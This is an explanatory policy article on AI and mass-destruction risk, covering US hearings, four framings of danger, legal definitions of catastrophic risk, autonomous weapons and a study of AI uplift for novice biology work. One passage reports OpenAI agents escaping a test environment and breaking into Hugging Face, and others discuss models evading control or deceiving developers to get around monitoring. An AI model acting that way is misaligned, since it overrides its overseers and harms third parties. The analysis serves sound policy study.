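# AI, mass destruction and military risk: what policymakers warn of and what they have done about it

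## Warnings, proposals and measures: how to tell them apart

Legislators, diplomats and company executives have warned for several years that artificial intelligence (AI) could help people kill on a large scale, or could produce weapons and systems that nobody controls. The UN Security Council held its first meeting on the risks of AI in 2023, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Since then, some governments have passed laws, some have signed pledges, and others have mainly talked. Anyone who wants to know what a company or an army now has to do needs to distinguish the laws from the pledges and the talk, though a single meeting can mix all three.

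One such meeting took place in the US House of Representatives on 16 April 2026, when two subcommittees of the Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The news agency AP reported that the discussion "took a turn toward the existential". Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the invited experts whether the country, in its race to build AI, "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Rep. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, raised the possibility of an AI system that would keep US forces from taking lethal action because it had judged the action immoral. Rep. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran. Rep. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the law should forbid AI systems from turning a person's likeness into pornography.

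The organisers had planned a narrower event. The Office of Rep. Eric Burlison's *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026) advertised a public, livestreamed session on economic growth and national defence. Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opened it as an "informal discussion" of how America "can and must win" the global competition in AI, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026). Neither the notice nor his opening statement mentioned a bill.

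### Who warns, and where

Legislators warn in hearings, in letters to companies and on social media. The largest wave of warnings came in September 2026, after researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, wrote that they were at the "concepts of a plan" stage. But a senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong".

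Executives warn about products they are building. On 23 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council that AI, badly managed, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman of OpenAI told the same meeting that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reported. Such statements are hard to weigh because they may run against the speaker's commercial interest, which would make them better evidence, but they are also claims about how powerful the product is.

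UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the most persistent voice on this at the United Nations, can urge states to make rules but cannot make them himself. In September 2025 he asked the Security Council for a legally binding ban "by next year" on weapons that kill without human control (Mishra, 2025, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*). On 24 November 2026, five weeks before that deadline, he was still asking states to start urgent negotiations (Yeni Şafak, *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*).

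### Four frames

Framing is the choice of what the danger is, who causes it and who should act. People who agree on every fact can still frame an event differently. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, treated the break-in as a matter of corporate responsibility and notified OpenAI's Sam Altman that his subcommittee was investigating, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue told the UN Security Council that the more important point was that "we defended ourselves with AI". He added that the firm had used a Chinese model because comparable American tools carried more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems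 grow more powerful*. Hawley's framing favours tighter supervision of developers, while Delangue's favours better access to defensive tools.

Four frames cover most warnings about AI and mass harm.

*Misuse by a person* occurs when someone who wants to do harm gets uplift from AI, meaning added ability compared with the tools they had before. The gravest version involves chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which is what "weapons of mass destruction" usually means. Because nobody knows in advance who the offender will be, the remedies tend to apply to whoever supplies the tool. In September 2026, for example, Sen. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working on a bill under which developers would test their models with government experts for nuclear and biological threats.

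*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Warnings about it usually concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws define these models by the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or both. Remedies range from testing and shutdown mechanisms to a ban on superintelligence, AI that would outthink the most intelligent humans.

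*Use by armed forces.* Here a state uses AI in war on purpose. Guterres speaks mostly about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The dispute over AI in the Iran war was largely about decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a person who formally decides. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, by the White House's count, and that critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, has answered that humans make the final decisions to strike, according to CFR's *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. If he is right, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the practice the critics object to.

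*Falling behind a rival state.* Here the danger is having too little AI, or having it too late. Robert Atkinson, president of the think tank ITIF and a guest at the April roundtable, argued that if China won the race, its military "would likely have superior weapons", a point he set down in ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026). In this view, safety rules hold a country back. Burlison said that American firms needed leaders who would fight for them rather than "regulate" American competitiveness "into mediocrity". President Trump took the same position at the UN General Assembly in September, where he said that the United States led China "by a lot" and that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

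Some speakers use more than one frame. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told a House committee in June 2025 that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and the other towards superintelligence. Beall (2025) called the second race unprecedented and harder to grasp. At the roundtable he reversed the usual argument, warning that the country could lose its edge if Congress *failed* to act on national security concerns. Guterres goes further, treating the race that Burlison wants to win as part of the threat. In his November speech, he named the "uncontrolled race" as one of three main risks.

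### A ladder from warning to enforcement

A frame identifies the danger a speaker has in mind. Six levels are enough to describe, separately, how far anyone has acted on that danger.

1. Warning: a public statement that AI could cause grave harm, whether or not it asks for anything.
2. Inquiry or hearing: an official body gathers facts. In April 2026 the chairmen of two House committees opened a joint investigation into the security risks of adopting Chinese-built AI models, as House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) noted.
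3. Proposal: a text that names who must do what, and when. It may be a bill, a draft treaty article or a draft rule.
4. Adopted voluntary measure: a pledge whose breach has no legal consequence. Six technology executives signed one with Trump in September 2026. It centres on internal and external auditors who would assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).
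5. Binding measure: an adopted text that creates legal duties, such as the safety laws for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois.
6. Enforced measure: an authority has used a binding measure against somebody. Governments abroad did so after people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to mass-produce sexual images of people who had not consented, an episode that Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, described.

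The rungs are unevenly spaced. An informal roundtable barely reaches the second rung, whereas a formal hearing has witnesses and usually a published record. On the same day as the April roundtable, another House committee held a formal hearing on what it called China's campaign to steal America's AI edge. The proposal rung also covers a wide range, from a discussion draft that a member has circulated to colleagues to a bill that one chamber has passed. Measures can also be reversed. Burlison praised Trump for revoking, on his first day back in office, President Biden's constraints on AI development.

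A danger that has led to a measure is not necessarily larger than one that has only drawn warnings, and the measure is not necessarily wise. Governments may enforce rules against a modest harm years before they agree on how to describe a catastrophic one.

Warnings and proposals are the hardest to tell apart, because speakers often say "we must act" in a tone that suggests a plan. A demand is concrete if it specifies who must act, what they must do, when the duty applies and what happens if they fail. "AI must never escape human control" specifies none of these. A concrete version would require the developer of a frontier model to shut it down and notify a regulator within a day if it acts outside its authorisation, or pay a fine. People can disagree about details such as the length of the deadline or the size of the fine, which is a fair sign that this version is a proposal.

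The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, meets the first requirements because it names actors and gives them duties. The actors are the companies that train frontier models, and their duties would include publishing information about the models, planning for severe risks and submitting to independent review. A safety incident would trigger a report, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The September accord also names actors and duties, but it is still voluntary, because a company that ignores it faces no legal consequence.

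Some statements that sound like legislation would not work as law. At the June 2025 hearing where Beall testified, Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said he was working on a bill that would require artificial general intelligence "to be aligned with human values" and to obey the laws that apply to humans. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* rightly quoted the remark as evidence that Congress was taking the subject seriously. But his wording put the duty on the AI system itself. A court cannot fine a model, so a workable bill would have to put the duty on a developer or an operator.

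A warning can also outline a proposal. Amodei told the Security Council that states should begin with narrow agreements, including a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and should notify one another of serious AI incidents. He specified who should act (states), what they should do and, for the notifications, when. However, he did so in a speech, and no state had to vote on it.

### The April roundtable on the ladder

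The table applies both tools to six statements from the roundtable, as AP and Burlison's published remarks give them.

| Speaker | Statement | Frame | Elements of a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane | The AI race may be "engineering our own destruction" | Loss of control | None |
| McGuire | A model could block lethal action on moral grounds | Use by armed forces | None |
| Ansari | Concern over the use of AI in the Iran war | Use by armed forces | An actor: the administration |
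| Timmons | Should AI pornography using a real person's likeness be illegal? | Misuse by a person | A possible prohibition, put as a question |
| Burlison | Without US leadership, the country will import AI on others' terms | Falling behind a rival state | An actor: the United States |
| Atkinson | The federal government should "seriously fund AI safety research" | Loss of control | An actor and a duty |

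All six are warnings rather than proposals. Atkinson came closest to making a proposal, but he gave no sum or date and, as a guest, had no power to introduce a bill. Crane's question is filed under loss of control because Atkinson replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", where "it" meant AI. Crane himself did not say how the destruction would come about, and his words could also fit war or terrorism.

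McGuire and Ansari were both concerned about military AI, but they wanted nearly opposite things, so their shared concern is almost no guide to how either member would vote. McGuire feared that software would restrain soldiers, while Ansari worried about what the administration was already doing with it. The background was a dispute between the government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) recounts that Trump had told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, yet the military reportedly used the company's model Claude in its attack on Iran. A rule that satisfied Ansari might well be the kind of restraint McGuire was complaining about.

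Timmons's question had the least to do with mass casualties, but its subject had advanced furthest toward becoming law. The Senate had unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill on AI-enabled sexual exploitation, three months earlier, and the House was considering it. The harm was already visible and had identifiable victims, which makes it much easier to specify who must do what than it is for Crane's question.

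Several remarks fit none of the four frames. Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not deal with the effects of AI on people's lives, and Ansari also mentioned energy use and the climate. Rep. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, had no faith in Congress "to actually put the common sense guardrails in place". Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. In early December, AP found several bills and discussion drafts in circulation and no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Democrats had not yet decided whether to create a special committee on AI, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

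## What counts as AI-enabled mass destruction

Since the 1940s, governments have mostly defined mass destruction by the type of weapon, even if it kills few people. Recent laws on frontier models also use the number of casualties and the dollar value of the damage. An event can meet one of these criteria but not the other, so which disasters a developer has to plan for depends on the law's wording.

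### The weapons list

The standard definition of weapons of mass destruction dates from August 1948, when the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments had to define them because it dealt with all other arms. It listed atomic explosives, weapons made of radioactive material, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also included any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other weapons on the list. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. Because it covers future weapons, people can now argue that an AI-guided weapon belongs in the category.

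The US criminal code has a longer list. Section 2332a of Title 18 covers weapons that work through toxic chemicals, biological agents or dangerous radiation, and any "destructive device", which includes ordinary bombs, grenades and mines. In 2015 a jury convicted Dzhokhar Tsarnaev of using a weapon of mass destruction at the Boston Marathon, where two pressure-cooker bombs killed three people. The section does not require that a weapon be able to harm many people. Another federal statute, on defence against such weapons, leaves out conventional explosives and mentions scale, but only as "a significant number of people".

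American AI policy began with the list of unconventional weapons. In September 2023 Sen. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, opened a hearing on threats from new technology. The transcript, U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows that her example of "so-called catastrophic risks" was AI that helps terrorists develop and use unconventional weapons. Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told the hearing that AI without guardrails could speed the spread of bioweapons, cyber weapons, nuclear weapons and "progressively more general intelligence", which no arms treaty lists.

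President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025, took a similar approach. It concerned models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, and it gave three examples: a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons, one that enables powerful automated cyberattacks, and one that evades human control through deception. A model could qualify on its capabilities alone, and the order contained no casualty figure.

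Members of Congress still often define these risks by listing threats. In December 2024 Hassan, Mitt Romney and three other senators introduced a bill against "extreme risks" from AI. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, identified these as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, similarly described the bill he was working on with Klobuchar in 2026 as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", Semafor reported.

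### From a list to a count

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was meant to prevent "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that, with limited human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so $500 million was the definition's only numerical threshold.

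Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. A client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), called it a "pared-back successor", but it did specify a number of casualties. An earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and a later Assembly analysis gives the figure of 50 that became law. The lower threshold widened the definition. Other changes narrowed it, such as referring to frontier models instead of the broader class of foundation models. The legislature's findings at the head of the act do not explain the choice of 50.

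The enacted wording appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws. "Catastrophic risk" has four parts, and all of them must be present:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. A developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm.
3. A single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
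4. In that incident the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; or it carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

Under California's SB 53, a model that evades control creates a catastrophic risk only if the escape could also kill or injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. Summaries tend to obscure this requirement. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, puts the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct in one list, so a reader could think any one of them is enough.

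The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, used a different causal test from California's. Harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which the Future of Privacy Forum considered a narrower standard of liability. Governor Kathy Hochul's opening proposal to replace that text was nearly identical to California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators won back only a handful of changes. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis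 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches California's almost word for word, as does the one in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

None of the three states defines "materially contribute". The phrase plainly covers a model that was one cause among several, but how much the model must add is less clear. The exclusion for public information suggests that a model would not qualify if it only gave a student instructions he could have assembled from textbooks in a month. If the model also corrected each of his mistakes, it arguably gave him help he could not have got from a textbook.

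The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, copies the same threshold and causal phrase. The version discussed here is dated 22 July 2026. Unlike the state laws, it adds cyber weapons to the CBRN list and replaces "expert-level" help with assistance "that is not publicly available", so even mediocre advice could count if nobody could find it elsewhere. The bill's standard for sufficient safety is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each, so a chance of 50 deaths would not rule a model out if the expected benefits were large.

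### Eight definitions compared

European and Chinese texts list dangers without specifying a number of victims. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, specifies four systemic risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons and could escape human control.

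| Text | Status, December 2026 | Threshold | Causal link | Misuse or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | "Mass casualties" (no figure) or, except for CBRN weapons, at least $500 million in damage | "Caused or materially enabled" | Both, but loss of control mainly where the model's conduct would be a crime |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident | "Materially contribute" | Both |
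| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | "Materially contribute" | Both |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | "Materially contribute" | Both |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Revoked, 2025 | No casualty figure; "serious risk" to security, the economy or public health | None; the model's capability is enough | Both |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | No casualty figure; four named risks | "Enabling" attacks or manipulation; none for loss of control | Both |
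| China's Framework 2.0 | Voluntary | No casualty figure | None specified | Both |
| FRONTIER Act, text of 22 July 2026 | Bill | As in SB 53 | "Materially contribute" | Both, with cyber weapons added |

A casualty figure is less precise than it looks, because a developer has to estimate in advance how many people a model might help to kill. Developers can still see from it which risks the legislature had in mind. A capability test can apply before anyone is hurt, but its result depends on what evaluators count as substantial help.

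The American laws and the FRONTIER Act apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. Harm from a smaller model falls outside them, however many people it kills. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. That review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the casualty figure of 50 will stay unless the legislature changes it.

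### Four hard cases

Suppose someone uses a frontier model's expert help to release a pathogen, and 30 people die. Under the US criminal code, the pathogen is a weapon of mass destruction, and it would be one even if nobody had fallen ill. The threshold in the state AI laws is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so 21 seriously injured survivors would be enough to meet it. These laws define catastrophic risk by the harm that is foreseeable, so the risk would count as catastrophic if the developer could foresee thousands of deaths, even if the outbreak stopped at 30.

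The reporting duty is harder to interpret. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". That could mean any harm from a dangerous kind of event, or only harm above the threshold. If the outbreak began as a laboratory accident, with no weapon involved, the CBRN clause in the American texts would not apply. The EU code would still cover it because it includes accidents as well as attacks.

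Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to write the malicious code for a cyberattack that closes hospitals, but its members choose the targets and run the operation. The three state laws count a model's assistance with only four kinds of weapon, none of them digital. They cover cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. The gang's attack would therefore fall outside the definition even if hundreds of patients died, although the same attack by an unsupervised AI agent would be covered. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap by adding cyber weapons, and SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for the attack.

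Closing hospitals may also cause less than the billion dollars in damage that the laws require. The British health department estimated that the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England, cost the National Health Service £92 million. A listed hospital company might lose a billion dollars in share value, but California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all exclude such losses from property damage.

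The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody. The state laws count loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and they apply the same condition to theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One clause that requires no injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that break out of a cybersecurity test meet that description. Obernolte's bill drops the injury condition for both loss of control and theft of weights, so it would make such a break-in reportable regardless of whether it involved that kind of deception.

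The AI laws are least likely to cover the deadliest of the four cases, a drone swarm that kills hundreds. If the US government used the swarm lawfully, the exclusion for federal activity would apply. If another state did so, a lawyer would have to show that the drones ran on a frontier model, though the software that steers a drone and recognises a target can be far smaller. The lawyer would also have to show that the model evaded control or that its conduct would have been murder if a human had done it, and killing an enemy soldier in war is ordinarily not murder. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. That leaves the older law of weapons and the question of whether a drone swarm belongs on the 1948 list.

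### Are cheap autonomous weapons weapons of mass destruction?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and three colleagues argued in a 2018 article, *Why You Should Fear "Slaughterbots"*, that small autonomous weapons could kill on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons analyst, made a narrower case about drone swarms in a 2021 article, *Meet the future weapon of mass destruction, the drone swarm*.

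1. The UN definition is open to any future weapon whose destructive effect is comparable to that of a listed one.
2. A weapon that finds its own targets does not need its own operator, so a few people could launch thousands at once.
3. Such weapons are, or soon will be, cheap enough to buy in those numbers.
4. A few people could therefore kill as many as a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon would.
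5. A swarm cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers, so its users cannot confine the harm to lawful targets.

There is good evidence that attack drones can be cheap. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official at the think tank CSIS, told Hassan's hearing that the Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in one month during the Battle of Mosul in 2016, and that about 100 of them delivered explosives. The drones typically cost $650. At that price 10,000 would cost $6.5 million, and Allen compared them with American missiles that can cost millions of dollars each. But people piloted the Mosul drones, so the episode is weak evidence about what happens when pilots are no longer needed. Allen used it to show that armed groups could now obtain air power, and he did not call drones weapons of mass destruction in his opening statement.

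Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, disputed that cheap drones would lead to mass killing in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017), the article Russell and his colleagues were replying to. He doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny killer drones, that defenders would find no answer to them, or that terrorists could mount a coordinated attack on that scale. Some of this is a prediction about how attack and defence will develop and could turn out wrong, but the objection is fair because even a large swarm does much less damage if nets or jammers can stop it.

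Whether a swarm counts also depends on which listed weapon it is compared with. The 1948 text permits comparison with either the atomic bomb, which killed tens of thousands of people in Hiroshima, or sarin, which killed just over a dozen in the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. A swarm could plausibly match the Tokyo death toll long before it came near Hiroshima's.

The premise about civilians raises a different difficulty, because scale and indiscriminate effect are separate properties. American incendiary bombs indiscriminately killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo on one night in March 1945, yet incendiary bombs are not on the UN list. The nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018 was a chemical weapon, even though it was aimed at one man and killed a woman who had nothing to do with him. The historical category depends on how a weapon works, not on how many people it kills or whether it kills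 indiscriminately.

Supporters of the argument also disagree about how well autonomous weapons can tell people apart. Kallenborn's case depends on swarms doing this badly. Russell has also warned that such weapons could do it well enough to hunt down people of one ethnicity or political view while sparing everyone else. The same swarm cannot pose both dangers. Using a swarm that fails to recognise civilians breaks the existing rule that attackers must distinguish them from combatants, whatever the swarm's size. If a swarm recognised its victims perfectly, its owner could use it for a massacre, but the problem would then be the owner's order.

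The argument from scale is therefore stronger without the premise about civilians. If a handful of people can kill thousands with weapons they bought for a few million dollars, states have reason to control those weapons whether or not they aim well. This is still a forecast, since no one has carried out such an attack. Calling these weapons "weapons of mass destruction" would change little in American criminal law, which already treats a grenade dropped from a single hobby drone as a "destructive device" and therefore as a weapon of mass destruction.

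### Does catastrophe talk crowd out everyday harms?

Critics say all these definitions focus on mass death and draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Vice President Kamala Harris made a version of this argument in London on 1 November 2023, the day Britain opened its AI Safety Summit. She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons were profound threats that demanded global action. Then she described an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same question about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

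The definitions support her on one point, since none of her three cases could count as a catastrophic risk under the state laws. A faulty algorithm might harm thousands of patients over several years, but through many small decisions rather than a single incident, and the laws do not include denying someone insurance in their lists of conduct. If legislators come to treat "AI safety" as a synonym for catastrophic risk, the term will exclude these harms.

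Other laws can deal with them. Biden's order, which he had signed two days before the speech, covered civil rights and workers as well as weapons. Six weeks before Harris spoke, Hassan, a fellow Democrat, had complained of the opposite imbalance, saying that Congress had paid considerable attention to many of AI's public safety risks and less to the catastrophic ones.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, stressed its immediate harms to society, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern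 about different risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which remained the greater concern.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and one fear displaces another. But the experiments measured what people felt shortly after reading a few headlines, while Harris was talking about what governments do. A legislature has a fixed number of hearing days, even if its voters can worry about two things at once. Evidence of displacement there would be bills on everyday harms that stalled because members had turned their attention to catastrophic risks. Congress's record in 2026 does not obviously fit that account, since the DEFIANCE Act, on sexual deepfakes, passed the Senate months before September's wave of warnings.

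## Biological and chemical weapons: the argument and the screening bills

Warnings about AI and biological weapons have led to one unusually specific demand, that companies selling made-to-order DNA and RNA be required to check what they are selling and to whom. The main Senate bill on the subject does not mention AI. The argument behind the demand has four premises, though legislators and executives seldom state them all.

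1. *Most people who might want such a weapon have lacked the knowledge to make one.* In June 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed an open letter about "knowledge barriers which have historically prevented bad actors from obtaining biological weapons", as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* quoted it.
2. *AI supplies the missing knowledge.* The signatories saw "a real possibility" that these barriers would "meaningfully erode". President Biden's 2023 order on AI rested partly on the same concern.
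3. *Some people would use that knowledge to do harm.* Sen. Tom Cotton said that American biotechnology was "too important to fall into the hands of bad actors", according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026).
4. *They could complete the physical steps that remain.* Cotton's bill, the U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), describes gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, as "becoming increasingly sophisticated and accessible".

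If all four are true, AI makes a mass-casualty attack more likely. Politicians usually mention biological and chemical weapons together, but the remedy and most of the public evidence concern biology.

### Was knowledge the barrier?

The first premise is partly right. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, had money and scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks failed. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, with years of practice and legitimate access to the material.

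Both cases suggest that would-be attackers lacked skill more than information. The Decoder noted that scientists have known for over 20 years that they can rebuild viruses from synthetic DNA. Much of what a biologist knows is tacit, meaning it is learned through practice and hard to write down. An AI model that just repeats textbook information would therefore remove only part of the barrier. To support the second premise, a model would have to help a beginner do laboratory work he could not otherwise do.

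### The trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using a harmless stand-in, on five tasks that together approximate building a virus. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions for reaching them.

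The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters companies add to block dangerous requests, so the experiment measured what the models could teach, which may be more than ordinary customers could learn from them.

The main test was whether someone completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

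Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. A modest benefit is most likely, but the interval includes the possibilities that AI had no effect or made success less likely.

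The AI group's advantage was clearer in partial progress, where it had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. AI helped less when participants had to choose the right genetic material, because the models often gave them the wrong answer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

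Over the eight weeks, participants who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Asking people how useful they expect a chatbot to be is evidently a poor way to measure uplift.

The trial is strong evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in one summer. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are more capable. It also doesn't show how much AI might help someone with a few years of training. The researchers looked for a larger effect among participants with more biology experience and found none, but very few had much of it.

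### What is known about newer models

AI models score far better on written questions than the laboratory results suggest. By June 2026 they were outperforming virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder. Hong and colleagues treat this gap as a reason to test people in real laboratories as the models improve.

For models released in 2026, much of the public evidence comes from the developers' own system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. In its February card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI placed the model in the "High" category for biology, which it uses for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under the safeguards it requires for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological,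 radiological or nuclear weapons.

These classifications are partly precautionary. A developer that cannot rule out the danger can put a model in the stricter category without having seen a novice succeed. The developer also chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides how much to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report. It called this external review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Outsiders will need more access like this to judge whether the categories are too cautious or too lax.

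The same digest summarised a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article by Matt Field, which found that many hurdles remain to making a bioweapon with AI. But one expert in the article expected "a much more risky circumstance" within a year if nobody intervened.

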